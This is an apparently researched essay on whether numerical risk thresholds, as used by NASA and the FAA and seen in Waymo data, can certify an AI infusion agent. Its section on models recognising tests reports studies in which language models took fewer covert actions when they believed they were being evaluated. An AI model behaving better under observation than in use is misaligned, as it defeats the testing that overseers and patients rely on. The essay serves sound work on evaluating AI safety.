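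Groen's presentation helps explain why the estimates were so inaccurate. Analysts can estimate the risk of a first flight, before anyone has shown that the vehicle works, or of a later flight, after experience has confirmed that it does. They can also assume a mature system, in which engineers have already found and fixed every problem they could control. Past programs assumed a mature system. But according to Groen, most of the risk in a new design comes from what engineers have not yet confirmed about it, and less comes from random part failures. The estimates also leave out many accident scenarios because analysts cannot model them explicitly.

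Groen describes a 2010 study of how the Shuttle's risk changed over time. It tracked improvements in the design, not in knowledge. If the figures Gerstenmaier quoted come from the same kind of analysis, the fall from 1 in 12 to 1 in 90 means the Shuttle became safer. The much larger gap between 1 in 12 and the original estimates is due to how little the analysts knew.

The Shuttle is also an unreliable baseline for judging its successors. In the introduction to *Commercial Crew Transportation System Certification Requirements for NASA Low Earth Orbit Missions* (2010), reproduced by SpaceRef, NASA said that a vehicle meeting the requirements would be roughly ten times safer than the Shuttle for ascent and entry combined. Challenger was lost during ascent and Columbia during entry, so the Shuttle's record for those phases is 2 losses in 135 flights. A limit of 1 in 500 is about seven times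 better than that record, and less than six times better than the calculated risk of 1 in 90. NASA must have started from a higher estimate of the Shuttle's risk or rounded up generously.

For Crew Dragon's first flight with astronauts, in May 2020, NASA calculated an LOC of 1 in 276, which met the 1 in 270 required by SpaceX's contract by about 2%. In the invented capsule, a 4% rise in the debris estimate would use up a margin of that size, and NASA's choice of debris model could easily change the estimate by more than that. The FAA counted 18 completed Dragon flights with people on board by 20 December 2025, none of them fatal. This record is encouraging, but 18 flights are far too few to confirm a figure like 1 in 276.

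Boeing's Starliner met its loss-of-crew (LOC) requirement on paper in August 2019, before the capsule had been to space. On its first flight that December, without a crew, a software error set the capsule's clock wrong and it never reached the station. After thrusters failed on the 2024 crewed test flight, NASA brought the capsule home empty and its two astronauts returned on a Dragon. Neither flight killed anyone, so neither strictly disproves the calculation, but the calculation was evidently little help in predicting how much was left to fix.

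### What NASA will tolerate on the Moon

NASA sets each threshold for a particular reference mission, so it can accept much more risk on a harder one. For the first two Artemis landings, it expected a threshold for losing the crew of about 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 from launch to splashdown. These figures come from a March 2026 report by NASA's inspector general, summarised in Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026).

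The overall threshold of 1 in 30 allows nine times the risk of a station flight and more than twice the rate at which the Shuttle actually lost crews. Operations at the Moon account for three quarters of it, or 1 in 40. The remaining 1 in 120 covers the launch, the journeys out and back, and the landing on Earth.

SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* points out that the inspector general wrote that report before NASA changed its plans. In February 2026, NASA added a mission in low Earth orbit ahead of a landing in 2028, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects After Mission Termination* (2026). The astronauts on the added mission will not go near the Moon, so a threshold of 1 in 30 would make little sense for it, and by NASA's definition it should have its own.

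### A design tool or a pass mark

NASA officials have never fully agreed on what the figure is for. The commercial crew program's manager repeatedly told GAO that it works best as a design tool, and both companies did add debris shielding to improve their figures. Groen likewise credits the policy with making programs consider the total risk to the crew while they can still change the design, instead of taking hazards one at a time.

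In the May 2011 memo, NASA's safety office used the chance of losing a crew as a safety threshold. If a capsule's risk exceeded 1 in 150, NASA would review whether to terminate the whole commercial crew program. Agency officials told GAO that they had never used this measure as a safety threshold before.

Using the estimated chance of losing a crew (LOC) as a pass mark seems to require the estimate to be accurate in absolute terms, and few of the people involved believe it is. The safety advisory panel warned in its report for 2017 against treating LOC as an absolute measure of the risk in actual operations. Gerstenmaier said it was good for comparing designs but not for measuring absolute risk. He admitted, though, that he had no better method, and attributed some of the figure's prominence to Washington's liking for simple answers.

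Gerstenmaier also warned that a company can improve the figure without making the vehicle safer. Adding a backup gives the estimate "a nice bump", but it also makes the vehicle more complex, and its parts may interact in ways nobody has foreseen. Suppose a backup halves the invented capsule's calculated entry risk, improving the LOC from 1 in 286 to 1 in 333. The analysts would calculate the same improvement even if the backup could also disable the primary system in a way they had not foreseen, because their model would not include that failure.

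He added that a vehicle rated at 1 in 75 might be safer than one rated at 1 in 100 if the second rating was much more uncertain. This is a little odd if both ratings are means, because a mean already reflects the uncertainty the analysts calculated. It makes sense if much of the uncertainty is outside the calculation, as the Shuttle's history suggests.

NASA's technical standard states that calculated values are "not in themselves sufficient to determine that a system is safe". Besides meeting the limit, a program must list the dangers that make up most of the risk and explain how it controls them. If a phase of the flight has neither a backup nor an abort, the program must justify that specifically. It must also show that the crew's means of survival would work under the conditions of a real accident and in the time available, and support the calculation with evidence from ground and flight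 tests.

A threshold can still be useful, mainly for rejecting designs. Dangers missing from the model can only add to the risk, so a vehicle that fails on the known dangers alone is probably not safe enough, unless the analysts overestimated them. A vehicle that passes may still have dangers that nobody has modelled. Even a figure that is only good for comparisons can serve as a minimum standard if everyone calculates it the same way. NASA lost much of that benefit when its offices used different debris models.

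### A loss-of-patient figure for the infusion agent

The equivalent figure for the infusion agent would be the probability that an error by the agent or the setup around it, in one run of up to three days, kills or permanently disables the patient. The definition has to specify the cause because many patients with septic shock die despite good care, whereas astronauts set out healthy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone raises the bed without moving the sensor in 2 runs out of 100, and that in 5% of those cases nobody corrects the dose before it does lasting harm. That gives a probability of 0.001. A blocked or empty drug line adds 0.0005, for a total of 0.0015, or 1 in 667. If the nurse is busy and the 5% becomes 20%, the total rises to 0.0045, or 1 in 222.

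The nurse matters here about as much as the abort system does for the capsule, and the people doing the calculation could disagree about whether to count her, just as NASA's offices disagreed about inspections. The maker would want to include her. A regulator might leave her out to measure the device itself, as NASA left out the station's help in 2015. Whoever set the threshold would have to decide in advance whether to count her and whose records to use for how often beds move. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the agent changes the dose because it misreads a note in the chart. There is no obvious figure for that chance, and omitting it makes the agent look safer than it is.

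## Whether an AI system can be held to such a number

A regulator could give the infusion agent a threshold of the same form as NASA's, for example that its errors may kill or permanently disable no more than one patient in every 1,000 runs, but someone would have to show that the agent meets it. NASA mostly calculates its figures from the failure rates of parts, but a neural network has no comparable parts. The obvious alternative is to run the agent many times and count its failures.

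The case for carrying a numerical threshold over to AI then has four premises:

- People can count the harm per unit of use, such as a flight, a mile or a patient.
- The trials resemble real use.
- The trials are independent, so the result of one does not help to predict the result of another.
- The system stays the same from the trials until the end of its use.

If all of these conditions hold, a threshold makes as much sense for an AI agent as for a capsule, whatever the system is made of. Even then, testing against the threshold can take a very large number of trials.

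### How many trials a threshold takes

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p need enough trials that a system failing at rate p would get through all of them only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

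For small p this is close to 3/p. A single failure during the trials raises the requirement to about 4.7/p.

| Limit to confirm | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 270 | 808 | about 1,280 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion per hour | about 3 billion hours | about 4.7 billion hours |

The last row is the standard for the most critical functions of an airliner, and 3 billion hours is about 340,000 years.

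The test can also fail systems that meet the limit. A system with a true risk of 1 in 540, half the limit of 1 in 270, has only a 22% chance of completing 808 trials without a failure. To pass nine times out of ten, a system would need a true risk of about 1 in 7,700.

Spaceflight falls far short of these numbers. With n trials and no failures, the highest failure rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The FAA had counted 18 crewed Dragon flights by December 2025, which gives 0.153, or about 1 in 6.5. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* counts only 12 crewed missions, probably because it leaves out private flights, and 12 flights give 1 in 4.5. Even if Dragon were only as safe as the Shuttle, which lost a crew about once in 68 flights, it would have had a 77% chance of completing 18 flights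 safely. At the pace so far, 808 flights would take about 250 years.

### Why NASA can calculate what it cannot test

NASA's figure of 1 in 276 for Dragon therefore comes from its risk model, not from the flights. Such a model greatly reduces the testing needed because it multiplies probabilities that engineers can measure separately. The invented capsule's rocket fails on 1 launch in 100, and its abort system then fails 5% of the time, so the combined risk is 1 in 2,000. Confirming that figure directly would take 5,990 launches without a loss, while confirming the two parts separately would take 299 launches and 59 abort tests, all successful. The separate tests are enough only if the abort tests reproduce the conditions of a real launch failure and nobody has overlooked another way to lose the crew.

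Neural networks don't divide into parts that each have a failure rate. Engineers can measure how often a valve sticks, but no single weight in a network is working or broken. An error comes from all the weights acting together on a particular input. For very small networks, mathematicians can prove that certain errors never occur, but the computation becomes unmanageable beyond a few thousand neurons. The equipment around the model, such as sensors, pumps and alarms, does have failure rates.

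On the other hand, running even 3 million simulated trials is mainly a matter of having enough computing power. But 3 million runs without a failure will not reveal a danger that kills 1 patient in 1,000 if the simulator leaves that danger out.

### A statistical certificate for neural networks

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a way to certify that a neural network meets a numerical risk limit without looking inside it. They begin by objecting that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require risk to be acceptable without giving a numerical limit or a way to check whether a system meets one.

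Levy and Perl's procedure has two stages. In the first, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of input variations, ε, within which the system must keep working. For a camera that looks for pedestrians, the range might cover glare, lens scratches and electronic noise. Because the choice of δ is a value judgement, Levy and Perl want the authority to make it publicly, before any measurements. This rule would have helped NASA's offices, which had different limits and debris models.

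The measurement then uses a tool called RoMA, which works as follows:

1. Take an input that the network classifies correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and generate many random variations of it within ε.
2. Run the network on each variation and record the highest confidence it assigns to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a standard mathematical transformation and check again.
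4. Use the fitted curve to calculate how likely a wrong answer is to score high enough to count as a failure.

A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs of the same kind and averages the results. It then adds a margin for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of random samples is likely to be from the true average. The network passes if the resulting upper bound is at most δ.

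On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have only 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. On language models, with random typing errors as the variations, the scores often failed the check for normality even after the transformation. The estimates were still close in the two cases that Levy and Perl quote, 94.44% against a true 94.61% and 93.94% against 93.84%. But they acknowledge that the method's formal guarantee doesn't hold without normality. They suggest switching to variations that do produce a normal distribution, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. That would restore the guarantee, but the certificate would then cover different errors from the ones the authority asked about.

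This accuracy is good for comparing networks but poor for certifying that failures are rare. An error of 0.17 percentage points is nearly half of NASA's limit of 1 in 270 (0.37%). It is more than a million times the one-in-a-billion limit that Levy and Perl adopt in their main example, an automatic braking system.

They present the braking system as a demonstration of the procedure and report no measurements from a real system. They note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to work out in advance how many samples a limit of one in a billion requires at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number, which is ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 billion billion images. Counting failures instead would take 4.6 billion trials without a failure, which is 500 million times fewer but still impractical.

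The fitted curve does not help much either. On a normal distribution, a probability of one in a billion is six standard deviations from the average, and a sample of a few thousand contains nothing that far out. The normality check can show that the middle of the curve fits, but the certificate depends on the extreme end. The units also don't match, because the limit is per hour of driving and RoMA's result is per varied image. A camera may take 100,000 images in an hour, most of them nearly identical to the one before.

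The procedure also starts only from pictures that the network already classifies correctly, so it doesn't count pedestrians the network misses in the original pictures. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or situations outside ε, and that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. Their first stage seems worth adopting with or without the second, since an authority that sets the limit and the conditions in advance can use any method of measurement.

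### Driverless cars as the best case

Driverless cars have come closest to demonstrating safety by use alone. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to do so. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. Showing that they were 20% better, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the first distance and about 500 years to cover the second. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

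The formulas have held up, but RAND's assumed fleet of 100 cars was much too small. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, questions that assumption. With 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, it would take 14 years instead of 400 to cover the 8.8 billion miles that RAND wanted for a precise estimate of the death rate.

In September 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June, in five metropolitan areas. They drove about 50 million of those miles in the last three months of that period. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

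In Waymo's earlier data, which run through March 2026, its cars were in about 3 crashes with serious injury or death over 220.6 million miles. At the human rate, they would have been in about 50. The 95% confidence interval around the count of 3 reaches only to about 9, which is too far below 50 for chance to explain the difference.

The comparison counts every crash regardless of fault. The human rates come from police reports in the same areas, and Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also corrects the human injury rate by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It doesn't correct the rate for serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are. It cannot adjust for time of day, and the human drivers include drunk drivers and people in old cars. The comparison leaves out freeways.

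Koopman points out in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that cars as new as Waymo's are much safer than the average car on the road, so part of the benefit could come from the vehicle. Insurance data suggest that this part is small. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars.

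The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Companies have had to report even trivial scrapes to the government, while people often don't report real crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised cars from several companies, 22% met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of the crashes that did, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

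The result varies a lot by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 76% lower than the human one in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had not driven far. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, and the choice of human drivers probably matters too. IIHS compared the cars with drivers across the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its comparison towards the streets its cars use. Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, since almost half of the 64 crashes involved a Waymo with nobody inside to be hurt.

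Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash, but at the human rate they would have expected only about one in 50 million miles, so a record of zero was fairly likely whether or not Waymo was safer. Waymo's 270 million miles are almost exactly the distance RAND called for, but RAND's figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Counting one such death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, treated the whole question as open. That view is hard to maintain for injuries after the IIHS study, but it is still reasonable for deaths.

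Waymo's evidence is nonetheless stronger than anything available for other AI systems in human-critical use, partly because the method suits cars. Crashes are easy to see, miles are easy to count, and the police have records of how people drive on the same streets. Waymo also collected most of this evidence while carrying paying passengers, so a regulator could not have obtained it by demanding it in advance.

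### New patients and new settings

Medicine offers many examples of systems that did well in development and worse in use. One of the best known is a warning system for sepsis, the condition the infusion agent's patients have, that hundreds of American hospitals were using. Its developer had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the system at one hospital, where it scored 0.63 and missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

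More recent language models know far more medicine, but their performance still depends on how they are used. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave three models written medical cases, and the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. When members of the public described the same cases to the same models in their own words, the participants named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time, no better than people without a model. They left out important details and misunderstood the answers. These were models from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. But testing the models alone could not have revealed these errors, because they arose in the exchange between the models and their users.

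Even small changes in the wording of an input can change how an AI system responds. Levy and Perl cite a 2025 study in which leading language models switched between refusing and answering harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time after minor changes in syntax. If every nursing note in a trial of the infusion agent came from one hospital, a regulator would learn little about how the agent would perform at a hospital where nurses use different abbreviations.

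### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a thruster on a test stand, a language model can pick up signs that it is being tested, and these can change what it does. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in a set of 1,000 transcripts. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect), while people scored 0.92. Later models are presumably better at this.

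Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as quietly withholding information or breaking a rule. In OpenAI's o3 model, such actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%, but the trained model also reasoned more often about being in a test. The researchers then varied how often this reasoning occurred, and found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested than when they did not. Some of the improvement was therefore probably due to the model recognising the test.

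If a model is more careful in tests than in use, 3 million tests without a failure show only that it rarely fails in tests, and running more of them doesn't help. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, which misled regulators for years until researchers measured the exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a language model can learn in training to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

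The size of the effect in a task like adjusting a pump is unknown. The experiments mostly covered situations with an incentive to misbehave, and an infusion offers few obvious ones. A smaller difference could still matter, for example if the agent called the nurse more readily when the patient's records looked artificial. Testers can make the trials harder to recognise by building them from real records, and can compare how the agent behaves in tests and at the bedside. That comparison works only for behaviour common enough to measure, such as calls to the nurse, not for rare fatal errors.

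### Repeated cases and changing software

Testers can easily produce many trials that are not independent. Suppose they create 20 simulated runs from each of 40 patients' records, for a total of 800. Runs from the same patient will tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.2, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, leaving the equivalent of about 167 independent runs. If none failed, they would confirm a limit of only 1 in 56. All copies of the agent also run the same model, so an error that one makes is likely to recur in the others.

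Waymo's recalls show how one fault can recur across a fleet with an excellent overall record. Its cars drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, and the company issued a software fix that it considered fully deployed by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, reopened the matter a year later because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) also reports that the agency is now examining whether the fix worked. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so none of these incidents would have affected the injury figures, even though the next one could kill a child.

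*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars on 30 November 2026 because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had recalled thousands earlier in the year after cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The injury comparison covers 270 million miles but excludes freeways, so it provides no evidence about the danger of cars entering closed freeway lanes.

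Each fix also changes the system behind the company's record. Waymo's miles since 2020 cover many software versions and several generations of sensors. If Waymo could count only its most recent 50 million miles, and nobody had died in them, it could claim with 95% confidence only that its cars kill fewer than 6 people per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate in RAND's report. Adding up all the miles makes sense if new versions are usually at least as safe as old ones. This seems likely for Waymo, because its injury rates have stayed low as it has expanded, but it is an assumption about how the company works and not a result of the trial.

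### A trial for the infusion agent

The infusion agent's figure depends heavily on the unit. An agent that adjusts the pump every five minutes for three days makes 864 adjustments. A developer who counted each one as a trial could claim to have confirmed a limit of 1 in 270 from a single patient. The claim would be worthless, because the adjustments share the same patient, sensor and notes. The limit would also be far too weak, because an agent that just met it would make about three harmful errors during each patient's stay. Counting hours instead has similar problems, and the danger varies over time, because handovers and the gradual withdrawal of the drug are probably riskier than steady control.

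The agent's risk is best measured per patient run, from the nurse's handover to the agent until the handover back, as in the earlier estimate of 1 in 667. Confirming that estimate would take 1,996 runs in which the agent and the equipment around it caused no death or permanent disability. A four-bed unit that was always full, with each run lasting three days, could complete about 487 runs a year and would need just over four years. Twenty such units would need about eleven weeks, but they would differ in staffing, equipment and how nurses write notes, so the result would be an average that might not hold for any one of them.

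Counting the failures would be much harder than counting crashes. Perhaps a third of patients with septic shock die, so the trial would include roughly 665 deaths. At a risk of 1 in 667, about 3 deaths or permanent disabilities would be the agent's fault, and doctors would have to identify them from the records. Randomly assigning patients to the agent or to a nurse and comparing death rates would remove the need for the doctors' judgement, but detecting a rise from 33.3% to 33.45%, with the confidence and power that RAND used, would take about 1.2 million patients in each group.

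It would be more practical to borrow NASA's approach only for the parts of the problem that allow it. Hospital records can show how often someone raises a bed without moving the sensor, which the earlier estimate put at 2 runs in 100. Testers can stage this error with a simulated patient, the real pump and a working nurse. If the agent or the nurse corrects the dose in time in all of 59 independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that the chance of missing it is below 5%. Multiplying the two figures puts the risk from raised beds below 1 in 1,000. The nurses would have to be busy with other patients during these tests and not know when the error was coming, since people also behave differently when they expect a test.

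The danger that the agent misreads a note does not break down like this. Testers would have to run the agent on thousands of real charts, but a recording shows only how the patient's blood pressure responded to the dose the nurse gave. Once the agent chooses a different dose, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and a simulator has to supply the patient's response. Testers could also run the agent silently beside a nurse who controls the pump. This would provide live notes and patients, but the agent's decisions would still have no effect, and it could notice that the pump was not responding to its commands.

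A regulator could then certify only that, for one version of the agent, in the hospitals and with the kinds of patient in the trial, the rate of fatal or disabling errors that reviewers could recognise was below 1 in 667 with 95% confidence. It could not certify a risk of 1 in a million, because that would require testing the agent on 3 million patients. A trial could not include that many real patients, and using simulated ones would mostly test the simulator.

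Refusing a certificate takes far less evidence than granting one. If the agent's true risk were 1 in 667, it would have only about a 1% chance of killing or disabling two or more of its first 100 patients, so a trial could stop as soon as it recorded two such cases among them.

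## Who bears the risk and who may accept it

Even if a trial confirmed that the infusion agent kills or permanently disables no more than 1 patient in 667, somebody would still have to decide whether that risk is acceptable. In American spaceflight, the acceptable risk depends on who is in danger. NASA accepts a risk of 1 in 270 on behalf of its astronauts. Private passengers may accept almost any risk, as long as the company has informed them of it. The limits are far stricter for people on the ground, who haven't agreed to any risk.

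### NASA's astronauts

NASA doesn't leave the decision to accept risk to astronauts alone, even though they apply for the job, train for years and understand the danger better than almost anyone. The Administrator approves the threshold, and the agency's safety policy (NASA, 2022) also requires the consent of an official who represents the people exposed to potential harm, unless NASA is following standards that already settle the matter. Any employee may refuse work if they consider its risk of death or serious injury unacceptable.

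NASA's technical standard normally requires *failure tolerance*, which means that the system can suffer at least one failure without a catastrophic event. Failure tolerance is impossible for some hazards, such as radiation or a strike by orbital debris. To exempt such a hazard, a program needs the agreement of its independent technical authorities and of the director of Johnson Space Center. NASA says the director's agreement is for "crew risk acceptance". The program must still control the hazard through approved standards and safety margins. The main structure and the walls of pressure vessels can rely on such margins without the extra agreement.

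The technical authorities consider whether the engineering supports the decision and whether the person making it has the authority to accept that much risk. The Johnson director accepts the risk for the crew, presumably because the astronauts are based there. Johnson also runs much of NASA's human spaceflight work, so the director is not entirely neutral, but the arrangement prevents a program manager with a schedule to keep from accepting the risk alone.

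Even when an official has accepted a risk, the crew may not know about it. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold, but nobody told the crew.

### Private passengers

A company that flies private passengers must follow Part 460 of the federal space regulations, *Human Space Flight Requirements* (eCFR, 2006). The company must give each passenger a written list of the known hazards that could kill or seriously injure them, and warn them that there are also unknown ones. It must describe the vehicle's safety record and let the passenger ask questions in person. The passenger then signs a consent form that names the vehicle and states that they understand the risk and are flying voluntarily.

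The company must also tell passengers that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. This applies even to Dragon, because NASA's certification covers only government astronauts, according to draft guidance in the FAA's *Informed Consent Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*. Congress gave the FAA the power to certify aircraft but not spacecraft, so the statement does not mean that the vehicle failed an inspection.

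Passengers also receive the national safety record. By December 2025, the FAA had counted 1,360 people on 419 flights, of whom 20 died or suffered serious injuries in five accidents. That is one accident in every 84 flights, but the count goes back to the X-15 rocket plane of the 1960s, and 14 of the 20 casualties were on the Shuttle, so it is a poor guide to any vehicle on which seats are now sold. The hazard list can be vague. Under the draft guidance, a company that knows of a danger in an engine's turbopump need only disclose a hazard in the propulsion system. The guidance is stricter about who informs and who consents. The company can't delegate the duty to inform, because it knows the vehicle best, and nobody under 18 can consent.

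Consent matters this much because Congress has largely barred the FAA from regulating the safety of people on board. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) traces the restriction to a 2004 law that gave the young industry eight years to develop with few rules. Congress has extended the restriction several times, most recently to 1 January 2028. The FAA can still restrict a design or practice that has seriously injured or killed someone, or that contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so. It can also set requirements for a company's crew, because the crew helps protect the public.

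It is unclear whether Congress will extend the restriction again. In 2023, a RAND review recommended letting it expire, and the FAA said that it and the industry were ready. But in April 2025 an industry committee said there was no urgent need for a new system. No tourist or government astronaut has died on a commercial flight, although a pilot died on a test flight in 2014. Even if the restriction ends on time, new rules will probably take years. The FAA plans to start developing them only after it ends, and in 2023 it estimated that a final rule would take about five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*.

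### People on the ground

For the public, the FAA sets numerical limits, which appear in eCFR's *Safety Requirements*. A casualty here means a death or a serious injury.

| Who is at risk | Limit for each launch |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole | 1 expected casualty per 10,000 launches |
| Any one member of the public | 1 in a million |
| Workers on neighbouring operations, as a group | 2 expected casualties per 10,000 launches |
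| Any one of those workers | 1 in 100,000 |

The same limits apply separately to each re-entry. Someone near both the launch and the re-entry could therefore face a risk of at most 2 in a million, while NASA accepts 1 in 500 for its crew during the same two phases. The crew's limit is about a thousand times looser, even though it doesn't count injuries that heal.

Suppose that a rocket fails on 1 launch in 100, and that each failure kills or injures an average of 0.01 people on the ground because most of the debris lands in the sea. The expected number of casualties per launch is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, exactly the collective limit. But a very reliable rocket could also meet this limit even if its rare failures would kill hundreds of people in a city. The FAA therefore separately assesses the harm a failure would cause. If any foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average,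 the company must be able to end the flight, for example by destroying the rocket, or must have demonstrated enough reliability. The first rocket would have to meet this requirement, because its failures cause 0.01 casualties on average.

In November 2026 the FAA proposed letting a company skip the casualty calculation for a vehicle that falls out of orbit uncontrolled. The company would instead have to show that the vehicle would break up enough to make multiple casualties from one event unlikely. The proposal is open for comment until 9 December and would leave the limits in the table unchanged, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026).

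All these limits apply per launch, so the total risk grows with the number of launches. At 100 launches a year, the collective limit allows one casualty per century. Elon Musk wants SpaceX's Starship to launch up to 10,000 times a year by 2030. At that rate, the same limit would allow one casualty a year.

The FAA used to limit the total risk to aircraft as well. Until June 2026, no more than 6,412 aircraft in any 12 months could cross the outer parts of the danger zones around launches and re-entries. This cap gave the FAA 95% confidence that debris would cause no fatal accident in 80 years, according to *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris under new policy* (Head, 2026). The figures imply a risk of about 1 in 10 million per crossing, since (1 − 0.0000001)^(6,412 × 80) is about 0.95. A cap on total risk matters more as an industry grows, since ten times as many crossings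 would reduce the confidence to about 60%, but growth also makes the cap harder to keep. The FAA has now dropped it, though it still keeps aircraft out of the most dangerous parts of the zones.

### Why a crew's threshold does not suit patients

NASA's 1 in 270 figure applies to people who sought out the risk and can refuse it. A patient with septic shock did not volunteer, has no training, and is often unconscious or too confused to refuse anything. Driverless cars raise the same problem because they put pedestrians at risk as well as the passengers who chose to ride in them.

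The number of people exposed also matters greatly. At a risk of 1 in 270 per patient-day, there would be about 37 catastrophic events a day across 10,000 beds, or 13,500 a year. At 1 in 270 per mission, with two station missions a year, NASA would expect one loss in 135 years.

Part of that contrast comes from changing the unit, because NASA's figure covers 210 days, not one. If 1 in 270 applied to a three-day run of the infusion agent, there would be about 12 catastrophic events a day across the 10,000 beds. At 1 in 667 per run, the invented estimate used earlier, there would still be about 5 a day, or 1,800 a year.

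This total affects how much safety a regulator can reasonably demand, though it's not obvious that it should matter to any one patient, whose own risk is the same whether the agent runs in ten beds or ten thousand. The benefits grow with scale too, but halving a risk of 1 in 667 would still spare about 900 people a year across 10,000 beds, and most of the cost of improving software doesn't grow with the number of beds. A small risk that is too expensive to remove from a capsule that flies twice a year may therefore be well worth removing from a widely used agent.

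### Comparison with human care

The best argument against strict limits is that patients are already in danger from human error. People under a rocket's path gain little from the launch, so they lose almost nothing when strict limits protect them. A patient who is denied the agent is cared for by a busy nurse, who also makes mistakes. If the agent makes fewer fatal errors than the nurse, a regulator who bars it for missing a stricter limit will cause deaths among patients who did not consent to that risk either.

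Some evidence suggests that automation could help. Desebbe and colleagues (2022) tested a fixed-formula controller in *Control of Postoperative Hypotension Using a Closed-Loop System for Norepinephrine Infusion in Patients After Cardiac Surgery*, a randomised trial with 40 patients. Blood pressure was too low about 1% of the time with the controller and about 12% when nurses adjusted the drug. The trial was much too small to compare deaths.

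For *Errors in Administration of Parenteral Drugs in Intensive Care Units* (Valentin, Capuzzo and colleagues, 2009), staff at 113 units in 27 countries recorded their errors with injected drugs over 24 hours. Of 1,328 patients, 12 died or suffered permanent harm because of an error, or 1 in 111. At that rate, 10,000 beds would see about 90 such cases a day. By this standard, even an agent that did such harm to 1 patient in 270 per day would be a large improvement.

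But the comparison makes the agent look much better than it should. The study covered all injected drugs, while the agent adjusts only one, so most of those errors would continue. The staff also had to judge whether an error had caused the harm, which is difficult with patients this ill.

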